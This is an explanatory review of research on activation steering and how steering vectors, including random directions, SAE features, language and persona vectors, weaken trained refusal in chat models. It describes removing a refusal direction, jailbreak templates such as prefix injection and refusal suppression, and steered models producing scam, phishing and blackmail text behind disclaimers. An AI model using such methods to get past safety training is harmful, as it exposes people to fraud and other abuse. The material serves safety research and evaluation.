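# Loss of Refusal and Safety Behavior as a Side Effect of Activation Steering

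## Activation steering, trained refusal and how harm is measured

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. A developer adds a fixed vector to the numbers passing through a chosen layer of the model, without changing the model's weights. Depending on the vector, the model may start to answer in Portuguese, flatter its user or produce its output as JSON, a structured data format. Most chat models have learned to refuse harmful requests, such as those for a scam email or bomb-making instructions, and that refusal depends on the same internal numbers that steering alters. In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether vectors chosen for harmless purposes weaken refusal as a side effect.

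### Adding a vector to the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token has a vector of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes up through the stack. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every layer reads it and adds something back. Within each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, a vector that someone inserts partway up remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

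Steering is one more addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the property.

Suppose the stream held three numbers instead of thousands, with h = (3, 4, 0), v = (0, −0.6, 0.8) and α = 2.5. Then αv = (0, −1.5, 2) and h′ = (3, 2.5, 2). If the third number tracks Portuguese, the developer may have wanted to raise only that number. But steering also lowered the second number from 4 to 2.5, because v has a component along it. If later layers use the second number for something else, steering has changed that too.

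The vector h in this example has length 5, so a strength of 2.5 is half the length of the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, also set strength relative to activation length. They scale v to length one and set α to between 0.25 and 2 times the average activation length at the layer. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, keep the vector at its raw length and multiply it by numbers from −1.5 to 1.5, so a strength of 1.5 means different things in the two studies. Studies also differ in which tokens they steer. Korznikov and colleagues steer both the prompt and the answer but skip special formatting tokens, while Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, add the vector at every token position.

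### Where steering vectors come from

The simplest way to choose a steering direction is at random. Korznikov and colleagues draw directions uniformly from all possible unit vectors. Because such a vector has no intended meaning, it is a useful control for the effect of any perturbation of that size, regardless of direction.

A difference-in-means vector does have an intended meaning. The developer runs the model on examples that show some property and on examples that do not, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

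v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it)

The best-known version is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They used multiple-choice questions about a trait. In one, they told the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asked whether it consented, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter that shows the trait appended and once with the other letter, and recorded the activations at that letter. They then took the difference between the two sets of activations and averaged it over hundreds of questions. Because the two prompts differ only in the final letter, subtracting removes most of what they share, such as topic, wording and length. Averaging gives a less noisy vector than an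 earlier method that used a single pair of prompts.

The contrast need not involve a trait. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) got a vector for JSON output in *Steering Externalities* by comparing the same queries with and without an instruction to answer in JSON.

The remaining source of steering directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the model's activations. It encodes each activation vector h as z = TopK(Wₑᵀh), where TopK sets all but the k largest entries to zero, so only a few of a very large number of units are active. It then approximately reconstructs the vector as ĥ = W_d z. Because so few units can be active at once, many come to respond to one recognizable concept, and researchers label them with it, for example "Portuguese" or "brand identity". Each unit, or feature, has a column in W_d that is a direction in the model's activation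 space. Researchers steer with the feature by adding that column to the residual stream.

### Why developers steer

Steering is appealing partly because it takes less compute than fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights by further training. Panickssery and colleagues made a CAA vector for a seven-billion-parameter model in under five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. The saving is useful but modest at this model size. Steering also needs no backward passes, the memory-intensive steps in which training computes how to change each weight.

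Probably more important, steering is easy to undo, because removing the vector restores the original model. A company can also run one set of weights and apply a different vector for each customer, which Xiong and colleagues give as a reason the method suits commercial services. The side effects that developers usually check for also looked small. In tests by Panickssery and colleagues, steering did not significantly change scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

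Steering also appeals to people because it seems easier to interpret than fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model differs from the original in billions of small ways that nobody can read, while a steering vector is a single object, often with a label. Korznikov and colleagues note that people often present steering as precise, interpretable and possibly safer than fine-tuning. But the label only describes what the direction is associated with, and adding the direction may change other things too, as the toy example above suggests.

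### How models learn to refuse

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, including harmful text. Developers then train it on example conversations, some of which contain refusals, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. The model generally keeps the ability to carry it out. Li and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe safety training as suppressing unsafe capabilities without erasing them, so anything that disrupts the suppression may bring them back.

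In 2024 researchers found a surprisingly simple handle on this mechanism. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took a difference in means:

r = (average h on harmful prompts) − (average h on harmless prompts)

They recorded activations at the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's answer. Each combination of layer and token position gave a candidate vector. The refusal direction is the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts while changing little else.

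Two interventions showed that the direction has a causal role. When the researchers added r to the residual stream at its own layer, models refused harmless requests; one version of Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. For the opposite test they removed the direction at every layer and every token:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Models that had refused nearly all harmful requests now answered many of them. This held across 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In the toy example, if r̂ were (0, 1, 0), removal would turn (3, 4, 0) into (3, 0, 0). The steering vector from before had already pushed that number from 4 down to 2.5 without anyone aiming at it, although whether real steering vectors do their damage this way is disputed.

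*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses this construction with a slight change, contrasting prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones. Other findings cast doubt on the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated the direction for recognizing harm from the direction for refusing, suggesting that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

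### Counting harmful answers

To test whether steering weakens refusal, researchers need a set of harmful requests, a way to present them to the model and a way to score its answers. Each of these choices affects the measured results.

Researchers mostly use two sets of requests, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as malware, fraud and disinformation, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request for a fake-charity business model is paired with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. HarmBench has 400 text requests, of which 200 are standard, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 100 come with supporting context.

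A researcher can put a request plainly or wrap it in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past refusal. Some jailbreaks are fixed templates. Prefix injection tells the model to begin with a sentence such as "Sure, here are step-by-step instructions", and refusal suppression forbids apologies and words like "cannot". Other jailbreaks, such as PAIR and TAP, are automated attacks that keep rewriting the request based on the model's replies. Researchers use plain requests to test whether steering alone breaks refusal, and jailbreaks to test whether steering makes an attack more effective. A steered model may still refuse plain requests but be easier to jailbreak than it was before steering.

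There are often thousands of answers to score, so another language model usually scores them. Early studies searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every answer without one as a success. This method works poorly. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. A phrase-matching judge agreed with the experts 56% of the time and flagged 64.2% of the harmless cases as harmful. Llama-3-70B, with a suitable prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. HarmBench's classifier agreed 78.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless cases.

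| Study | Harmful requests | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | JailbreakBench, plain | Qwen3-8B |
| Li and colleagues | JailbreakBench, plain and in two templates | GPT-4o-mini |
| Li and Kasneci | JailbreakBench, plain, in three templates and under three adaptive attacks | StrongREJECT |
| Xiong and colleagues | HarmBench, plain and under three adaptive attacks | HarmBench classifier |

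A judge that labels too many answers as harmful inflates the measured harm rates of both the steered and unsteered models, so the difference between the two rates is usually more reliable than either rate alone. The difference can still be misleading if steering changes the style of the answers in a way that confuses the judge.

Strong enough steering turns the output into gibberish, which a judge that only looks for a missing refusal would count as harmful. Korznikov and colleagues told their judge to mark incoherent or repetitive text as safe. People then checked 100 answers the judge had marked harmful and agreed on 94. This check doesn't measure how many harmful answers the judge missed, so the resulting rates are closer to a lower bound. Li and colleagues instead exclude incomprehensible answers from the count. If 8 of 100 answers are harmful and 20 are gibberish, the harm rate is 8%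 when gibberish counts as safe and 10% when it is excluded. The difference was small for Li and colleagues because almost all of their runs had less than 5% gibberish.

StrongREJECT addresses the same weakness by grading how useful the answer is. Its scoring prompt, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), asks whether the model refused, then how convincing and how specific the response was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that earlier automated judges significantly overstated how well jailbreaks work. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens a model generates could shift measured success by up to 30% under phrase matching.

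Three rates are calculated from the scores. The harmful compliance rate is the share of responses to plainly worded harmful requests that the judge marks as harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. It can refer to plain or wrapped requests, so interpreting it requires knowing which kind was used. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Without this rate, a vector that made a model refuse everything would appear to improve safety. Li and Kasneci measure it on 100 ordinary instructions and 250 prompts from XSTest, a set designed to detect exaggerated caution.

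Changes in these rates are easy to misread because some are reported in percentage points and others relative to the starting rate. Xiong and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after steering it towards compliance. They describe the rise in TAP's success rate from 20% to 34% as an increase of 14%, which counts percentage points, and the rise in PAIR's from 10% to 20% as a doubling, which is relative. TAP rose by 14 points, or 70% of its starting value, and PAIR by 10 points, or 100%, so which attack gained more depends on the measure. The test had only 50 requests, so these gains amount to seven more harmful answers for TAP and five for PAIR. The headline figure of "up to 57%" from Li and colleagues is also a difference between two rates, and so means percentage points. A relative rise cannot be computed where the unsteered model never complied, as in the experiments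 of Korznikov and colleagues.

Earlier work on fine-tuning gave reason to suspect that harmless changes to a model could weaken refusal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests whose responses received the worst harmfulness score rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Unlike fine-tuning, steering does not change the weights, so it remained unclear whether a steering vector chosen for a harmless purpose would also weaken refusal.

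## Random directions and benign concept features

Earlier studies of steering and safety mostly dealt with vectors designed to break refusal. Korznikov and colleagues instead tested steering that wasn't intended to cause harm, using random directions and SAE features, most of which represent ordinary concepts. Without steering, Llama3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, refused all 100 harmful requests in their test. With steering, it gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time on average, and the rate was the same for random directions and SAE features.

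### How the researchers tested the vectors

The researchers tested 1,000 random directions on each of three open models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, using the JailbreakBench requests as plain prompts. They tried every direction on every request, which produced 100,000 answers per model. They added each vector at the model's middle layer, with a strength of 0.75 times the average activation length for Llama and 0.5 times for the other two.

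A vector of this size changes the activation a lot. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any particular activation. The activation and the added vector therefore form the two short sides of a right triangle. If the activation has length 1 and the strength is 0.75, the result has length

√(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25

and points about 37 degrees away from the original. At a strength of 0.5, the result is about 12% longer than the original and points 27 degrees away.

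The steered models still worked. Korznikov and colleagues chose these strengths because they had little effect on MMLU scores, and Llama's accuracy fell by less than 1%. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so it doesn't test whether a steered model still writes sensible long answers. But the judge in this study counts incoherent text as safe, so a vector that ruins the model's writing lowers the measured harm rate.

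Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, trained the SAE on layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B and designed it for interpretable steering. The researchers tested 1,000 of the SAE's features on the same 100 requests, again at a strength of 0.75. They used no other SAE, so their comparison between SAE features and random directions covers only one layer of one model.

### Harmful answers under random steering

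Steering in random directions produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time in Llama3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

The rate of harmful answers was above zero in all ten JailbreakBench categories but varied widely. Llama gave harmful answers to 13% of fraud and deception requests, compared with 0.1% in each of the categories for sexual content and economic harm (about ten answers out of 10,000). Because each category has ten requests, fraud and deception accounts for more than a quarter of Llama's harmful answers. A company concerned mainly with scams can therefore expect a higher rate than the average.

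An average over vectors is also not quite what a developer needs to know. A developer usually picks one vector and applies it to every request, so it matters how many vectors are bad and how bad they are. Of the 1,000 random directions, 387 made Llama give a harmful answer to at least five of the 100 requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the number was 313. So if a developer added a random direction to Llama at this strength, there would be a better than one in three chance that it broke at least five requests. (A vector "breaks" a request here if the steered model gives a harmful answer to it.)

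### How reliable the rates are

The rates depend on the judge, Qwen3-8B, which labeled each answer as safe or unsafe. Under its instructions, an answer is unsafe only if it carries out the request or gives details that make the request much easier to carry out. Discussing the topic isn't enough, and an answer to a request for malicious code must contain code that runs. A disclaimer doesn't affect the label.

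People checked 100 answers that the judge had labeled unsafe, one for each request and all from Llama under random steering, and agreed with 94 of the labels. If this 94% precision held for all the unsafe labels, Llama's rate of unsafe answers would fall from 4.6% to about 4.3%. With only 100 answers checked, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 98%. Errors matter most in the categories with almost no harmful answers, where a few mistakes could account for much of the rate.

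The check did not count harmful answers that the judge mistakenly labeled safe. These could matter more, because the judge labeled over 95% of the answers safe. If one in 100 of those answers was harmful, the rate for Llama would rise by about one percentage point. The check also left out Qwen2.5-7B and the SAE features. Comparisons between models or kinds of vector assume that the judge was equally accurate for all of them.

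The 0% baseline is also less exact than it looks, because it rests on one answer per request. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so an unsteered model gives the same answer every time. Deployed models usually pick tokens partly at random, and a model that complied with a request once in 50 random tries could still score 0% under greedy decoding. This probably explains little of the effect, since safety-trained models rarely answer such plain requests. But a better comparison would sample many answers from the unsteered model too.

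### Why the published figures differ

In September 2025, the researchers reported that random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. In their February 2026 revision of the study, the range was 1% to 13%.

| Result | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range for random directions | 2–27% | 1–13% |
| Random directions, Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 3.8% |
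| SAE features, Llama3.1-8B | 11% | 4.6% |
| SAE features that broke at least five requests | 668 of 1,000 | 353 of 1,000 |
| Most requests broken by one SAE feature | 49 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

The figures dropped mainly because the first version used much larger steering strengths, so the drop doesn't mean that the models became safer or that the original measurements were wrong. The February figures are the better guide for somebody who wants to steer a model and still use it, because the researchers chose strengths that would leave the model's general knowledge almost intact.

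The February range covers differences between prompts as well as between models, so 13% is not a typical rate. The revision also reports a higher rate for a single request for bomb-making instructions, which Llama complied with for 18% of random directions at the largest strength.

The revision also keeps some old figures. One chart caption still lists 668 features that broke at least five requests, while the current count is 353. Another caption gives an overall rate of 4.5% to 5.6% for Llama, while the main text gives 4.6% for both random directions and SAE features. A later forum post by one of the researchers combines the old range of 2% to 27% with the new counts of 353 features and 35 requests. Anyone quoting the study should check which steering strengths a figure comes from.

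### Are SAE features worse than random directions?

In the September version, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that SAE features were even more dangerous than random directions. They illustrated this with harmful compliance rates of 11% for SAE features in Llama3.1-8B and 10% for random directions in Qwen2.5-7B. Since the two rates came from different models, the difference could just reflect the models.

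The better evidence for the claim comes from a test that held the model, layer and strength fixed, in which SAE features had a compliance rate one to four percentage points higher than random directions. This test used 1,000 vectors of each kind but only one request, the one about bombs. Steering was also fairly unlikely to make the model comply with that request. At a strength of 0.75, only 1% of SAE features did so, well below their average of 4.6% across all 100 requests. Refusal varies so much between requests that a gap on one of them is weak evidence of a gap on the others.

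The gap disappears on the full benchmark, where random directions and SAE features each produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time in Llama. Slightly more random directions than SAE features produced harmful answers to at least five requests (387 against 353), but if the two were equally harmful, a difference of this size would occur by chance about one time in nine.

This comparison is also flawed because the researchers added the random directions at the middle of Llama's 32 layers but had to add the SAE features at layer 19, where Goodfire had trained the SAE. They also found that random steering is much less effective in late layers. Layer 19 is only a little past the middle, but using it may have weakened the SAE features' effect. If so, the features could damage refusal somewhat more than random directions at the same layer. Testing random directions at layer 19 on all 100 requests would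 settle this.

The claim that SAE features are worse than random directions has not yet been proven. In the abstract of their revised paper, Korznikov and colleagues describe the harmful potential of the two as "comparable", although the introduction still mentions the gap of one to four points. Even equal rates count against the idea that interpretable steering is safer, because a developer who picks a feature with a clear meaning gets no measurable protection compared with somebody who adds noise.

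### A partial replication

The closest thing to an independent replication comes from Alibaba researchers. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the Qwen3 models and looked for features that would make the models refuse more often. As a control, they also steered with a random SAE feature.

The random feature nearly eliminated refusals. On 572 harmful instructions, the refusal rate fell from 76% to 1.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 41.7% to 0.3% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The feature that the researchers had picked for its link to refusal raised the rates to 93% and 66.7%, respectively.

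These drops are far larger than any that Korznikov and colleagues report, but they measure something different, because He and colleagues counted refusals by matching a list of 12 phrases, so gibberish counted as a non-refusal. Gibberish may have been common. When the researchers steered too strongly with their refusal feature, refusals of harmful requests also fell to near zero, and they suggest that such strong steering disrupts the model's reasoning. A random feature may have done the same at a lower strength.

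The Alibaba results support part of the original finding. In a newer family of models, with a different SAE, steering with an arbitrary feature stops the model from refusing in its usual way. The results don't measure how often the model then gives useful help with something harmful. Repeating the experiment with a judge that reads the answers would take little effort and would show how much of the drop in refusals is real compliance.

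### What the labels reveal about the danger

Of the 1,000 SAE features that Korznikov and colleagues tested, 817 made the model comply with at least one harmful request. The worst feature, which represents modal verbs such as "can" and "must", did so for 35 requests, and the next two did so for 29 each. The features' labels were little indication of this effect. In the September version of the paper, the most harmful features had labels such as "brand identity", "physical positioning" and "technical implementations". When the researchers steered Llama with a feature for Portuguese, the model switched to Portuguese, as intended, but it also answered a harmful request that it had refused before.

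The researchers found almost no overlap between the feature for modal verbs and the refusal direction, although the two might seem related because refusals often begin with "I can't". It is easy to invent similar explanations for other features after the fact, based on their labels.

The harmless labels are also not very surprising, because most concepts in a large body of text are harmless, so most SAE features will have harmless labels. If random directions can break refusal, many ordinary features should be able to as well, and some of them will end up at the top of the list. The result shows that a harmless label is weak evidence that a vector is safe, but it doesn't show that concepts like brand identity have a special connection to crime.

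Some features are clearly much more harmful than others. If every feature had the same 4.6% chance of breaking each request, independently of the others, only about ten of the 1,000 features would break no requests, and the worst would break about a dozen. In fact, 183 features broke none and the worst broke 35. The direction of the vector must therefore matter as well as its size. However, the labels don't show which features are the harmful ones.

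The same problem appears with vectors for languages. The team also made difference-in-means vectors that steer Llama3.1-8B towards a particular language, and the harmful compliance rates were very different:

| Language | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 12.4% |
| Turkish | 9.9% |
| French | 2.4% |
| Arabic | 0.9% |

The rate for random directions in the same model was 4.6%, so the Russian vector was far worse than a typical random direction, while the Arabic vector was much safer. A developer who tested only the French and Arabic vectors might conclude that language steering is fairly safe, and then add the Russian vector without realizing that it is unsafe.

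No obvious property of the languages explains this order. One of the researchers guesses that it is an accident of this model and would not carry over to others. Part of the difference could also come from the judge, which may detect harmful answers better in some languages than in others. Still, the results extend the finding beyond SAE features to difference-in-means vectors, a standard steering tool, used here for the benign purpose of switching languages.

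### A test on Goodfire's public interface

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public interface for steering Llama3.1-8B. They kept the default settings, so they used a steering strength that Goodfire had chosen for ordinary use. In the experiments above, the researchers chose the strengths themselves, and these may be higher than a company would use.

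The steered model complied with harmful requests here too. The published examples include requests for a scam email, a phishing email and a blackmail message. In some answers, the model began with a disclaimer, such as that it was not really going to write the scam or that the text was for education only, and then wrote the full text. The researchers call this "disclaimer-then-compliance". In other answers, the model presented the harmful material as part of a story or a hypothetical scenario, although the user had not asked for fiction.

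Both patterns could mislead somebody who checks a steered model by skimming its answers, because the opening lines look responsible. An automated filter that searches for cautious phrases might also count these answers as refusals. The judge in this study ignores disclaimers, so it would count them as harmful if the rest of the text carried out the request. The patterns also suggest that steering doesn't simply switch off the model's caution, since the model still produces some of the language that goes with refusing but then answers anyway.

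The test shows that an ordinary-looking feature at a vendor's default strength can break refusal, but not how often this would happen to a customer who picked a feature for some real purpose. The researchers picked "brand identity" because it had been highly effective in their earlier experiments, and they published five examples rather than a compliance rate.

### Weak transfer between requests

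None of the 1,000 SAE features that Korznikov and colleagues tested broke nearly every request. The worst feature broke 35 of the 100. If a few vectors did break nearly every request, developers could find and avoid them.

They also tested whether success in one category of harm predicts success in another. They took all the features that had made the model comply with at least one request in a category, such as economic harm, and calculated how often these features succeeded on a random request in a different category, such as fraud. They then compared this rate with that of features in general on the second category. If success with economic harm didn't predict success with fraud, the two rates would be the same. In the September version, which describes the test for the three easiest and three hardest categories, the rates were often nearly the same. The only visible pattern was that features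 that succeeded in hard categories were slightly more likely to succeed in easy ones. Random directions also transferred poorly between categories in Llama, Qwen and Falcon.

There is some transfer between requests. In the counts above, some features break many more requests than chance would allow, so a feature that has broken one request is more likely than average to break others. But this tendency is too weak to be much use for prediction. The model may still refuse a handful of harmful test requests under a given vector and then comply with the next one, which makes it hard to screen vectors in advance.

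Weak transfer is no defense against attackers either, because they can combine such vectors into a stronger attack that works on many more requests.

Other kinds of steering vector do transfer widely. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on programming answers with security flaws. They then ran both models on the same 6,000 prompts and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Adding the average difference to the original model made it give coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, although the vector came only from programming. Without steering, the model gave almost none. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers on both benchmarks.

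Cao and colleagues present their work partly as a response to the weak transfer in the earlier study, and they attribute the disagreement to the limited range of settings that researchers had tested. The origin of the vectors seems the most likely explanation. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment, and the vectors of Cao and colleagues capture the change in activations that such training produces. Random directions and features for brand identity or Portuguese do not come from such training. They seem to disturb refusal more haphazardly, so each one makes the model comply with a different, scattered set of requests that it would otherwise refuse.

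## Vectors for character traits and personas

A developer is more likely to steer a model towards a character trait than along a random direction. A tutoring company, for example, might want a warmer model, or one that flatters students less. Li and colleagues tested trait vectors on six chat models and found that, depending on the trait, steering raised the jailbreak attack success rate (ASR) by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

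### An audit of nine traits

The researchers built CAA vectors for nine traits: sycophancy, hallucination, openness, self-awareness, survival instinct, corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), a preference for quick rewards, willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. Some of these traits are undesirable, but none is explicitly about refusing requests. The researchers chose them partly so that any change in refusal would be a side effect.

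The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered one layer in each model, chosen because steering there strongly affected answers to harmless prompts. They gave each steered model the 100 JailbreakBench requests in plain form, then again inside the prefix-injection and refusal-suppression templates. They collected one answer per request, so one percentage point is roughly one answer.

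On plain requests, steering usually changed the ASR by less than 15 points. With a template, some traits raised it by more than 30. The table gives the average size of the change, up or down, over all traits and strengths, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain request | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
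| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

These averages include weak steering and traits with little effect on safety, so a single strong vector can reduce safety much more than the average. In the three larger Qwen models, steering had an effect several times larger on requests in attack templates than on plain requests. In the other three models, the templates added a few points at most.

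In one example from Qwen2.5-14B, the model complied with a harmful request only when steering was combined with a jailbreak. The researchers steered the model towards sycophancy at the highest strength and asked for instructions for making and distributing counterfeit money. The model refused the plain request with or without steering. Under both jailbreak templates, it refused without steering but gave step-by-step instructions with it. Testing this vector only on the plain request would have missed the problem.

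### The 42% example

The opening illustration in the audit, a March 2026 preprint, looks inconsistent with these results. According to the illustration, steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised its ASR from 4% to 42% without any attack, and to 80% with a simple attack. The 38-point rise on plain requests is more than twice the 15 points that the text gives as the usual limit, and about 11 times the average rise for this model.

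Both figures could be right. If the average covers nine traits at six nonzero strengths, the 54 changes add up to about 180 points. A single change of 38 points would be about a fifth of that total, making self-awareness an extreme outlier. However, the text doesn't mention such an exception and describes the effects on plain requests as modest. The abstract of the July 2026 version repeats the figures of 57 and 50 points but omits the example. So 42% is a poor guide to what trait steering does without an attack, and a developer should expect most vectors to cause a change of a few points.

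### Traits that made models refuse more

The vectors for sycophancy, openness and self-awareness generally raised the ASR, while those for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. The sycophancy and openness results make sense, since a more agreeable model might also be more willing to help with a crime. But nothing about coordinating with other AIs suggests caution. As with SAE features, a vector's label is a poor guide to its effect on the ASR. Li and colleagues attribute the effect to how much each vector overlaps with the refusal direction.

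Subtracting a vector roughly reversed its effect, which matters because developers often steer away from traits they dislike. Subtracting the sycophancy vector to make a model less flattering will probably also make it harder to jailbreak, but subtracting the anti-LGBTQ vector to make a model more tolerant will probably make it easier to jailbreak.

In the Qwen models, the anti-LGBTQ vector sharply raised the false refusal rate, while the self-awareness vector lowered it. These vectors seem to change how readily the model refuses any request, so a lower ASR doesn't mean that the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

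The results for some traits are less reliable than for others. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is instructed to count an otherwise harmless answer as jailbroken if it contains misleading information. A hallucination vector is designed to make false statements more likely, so part of its measured effect on safety could just be false statements in otherwise harmless answers.

The tests of general ability also have problems. Li and colleagues report that steering left ability almost unchanged, but Llama's MMLU score fell from 59.6% to as low as 51.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 46.1% to as high as 58.4%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, each Qwen model got the same score to one decimal place under every vector tested. This would be very surprising if steering was active during the test.

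### The model's picture of the user

Steering can also change a model's representation of the user. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) made CAA vectors for user personas such as "altruistic", "selfish" and "law-abiding", and added or subtracted them in Llama-2-13B-Chat. The model refused all the harmful requests in their original dataset, so they had another language model reword them to sound less suspicious. Without steering, Llama answered 39% of the 100 reworded requests in the test set.

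Subtracting the "selfish" vector, which should make the user seem less selfish, raised this rate to 52%. Subtracting a vector meant to steer refusal directly, made from questions about declining to answer, raised it only to 42%. The paper gives these increases as 35% and 7.7% relative to the starting rate, which equal 13 and 3 percentage points.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had weak evidence for their conclusion that changing the model's picture of the user affects refusal more than steering refusal itself. If the two tests were independent, a gap of ten answers in 100 would occur by chance about one time in six. The "selfish" vector was also the best of many, and they chose the steering layer by its success rate. Their automated rater counted an answer as a success if the model merely showed willingness to help, and human raters often disagreed about the same answers.

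Arditi and colleagues' work from the same year weakens the conclusion further. They suppressed refusal far more thoroughly by removing their refusal direction at every layer. The vector in the earlier comparison, which came from multiple-choice questions about refusing and acted at a single layer, was probably just a weak way to steer refusal.

Still, the study was early evidence that a vector with no obvious link to refusal could weaken it. It also showed that steering and prompting can have different effects. When the researchers described the user in the prompt instead, only one of the four favorable descriptions, "curious", significantly raised the response rate. They speculate that the model discounts users' favorable descriptions of themselves.

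### Big Five personalities

In a more recent study, *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between steering and prompting. They gave models personalities based on the Big Five, the five traits that psychologists most often use to describe character. They made a CAA vector of length one for each trait and added it at eight layers, or subtracted it to get the opposite trait. They then gave each steered model about 380 harmful requests and judged the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

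Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 3.3% of the requests when a system prompt described it as a balanced, helpful assistant. With steering, the rates were much higher:

| Trait | Steered towards high | Steered towards low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | 8.7% | 62.5% |

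Steering toward a persona that was both conscientious and agreeable produced the highest rate, 81.8%. When the researchers described this persona in a system prompt instead, the rate was only 3.7%. They call this the "prosocial persona paradox". High neuroticism showed the reverse pattern, with a rate of 31.3% under a prompt and 8.7% under steering. So a developer can't test a persona with a prompt and assume that the steered version will be equally safe.

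The paradox may have less to do with prosocial traits than its name suggests, because high openness alone did almost as much damage as conscientiousness and agreeableness together. The combined persona also adds two vectors, so it steers the model more strongly than a single trait does.

In the earlier audit, opposite directions had roughly opposite effects, but here both ends of four traits raised the rate by at least 25 points. This suggests that much of the damage comes from disturbing the model, whatever the trait. Direction clearly matters too, since the single-trait vectors, all of the same length, produced rates from 8.7% to 81.0%.

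Random vectors of the same length at the same eight layers would help separate the two effects, but the study reports no such control. It also reports no steered neutral persona for Llama. Korznikov and colleagues found a rate of only 4.6% for random directions in this model, but they used different requests, a different judge and a single layer, so the two rates aren't comparable.

To check whether they had steered too hard, Li, Yang and colleagues had another model rate how strongly Llama expressed three of the personas in answers to everyday prompts. The steering strength they had used matched the effect of a system prompt better than any other strength they tried. They also report that the harmful answers from the conscientious and agreeable persona were coherent and on topic.

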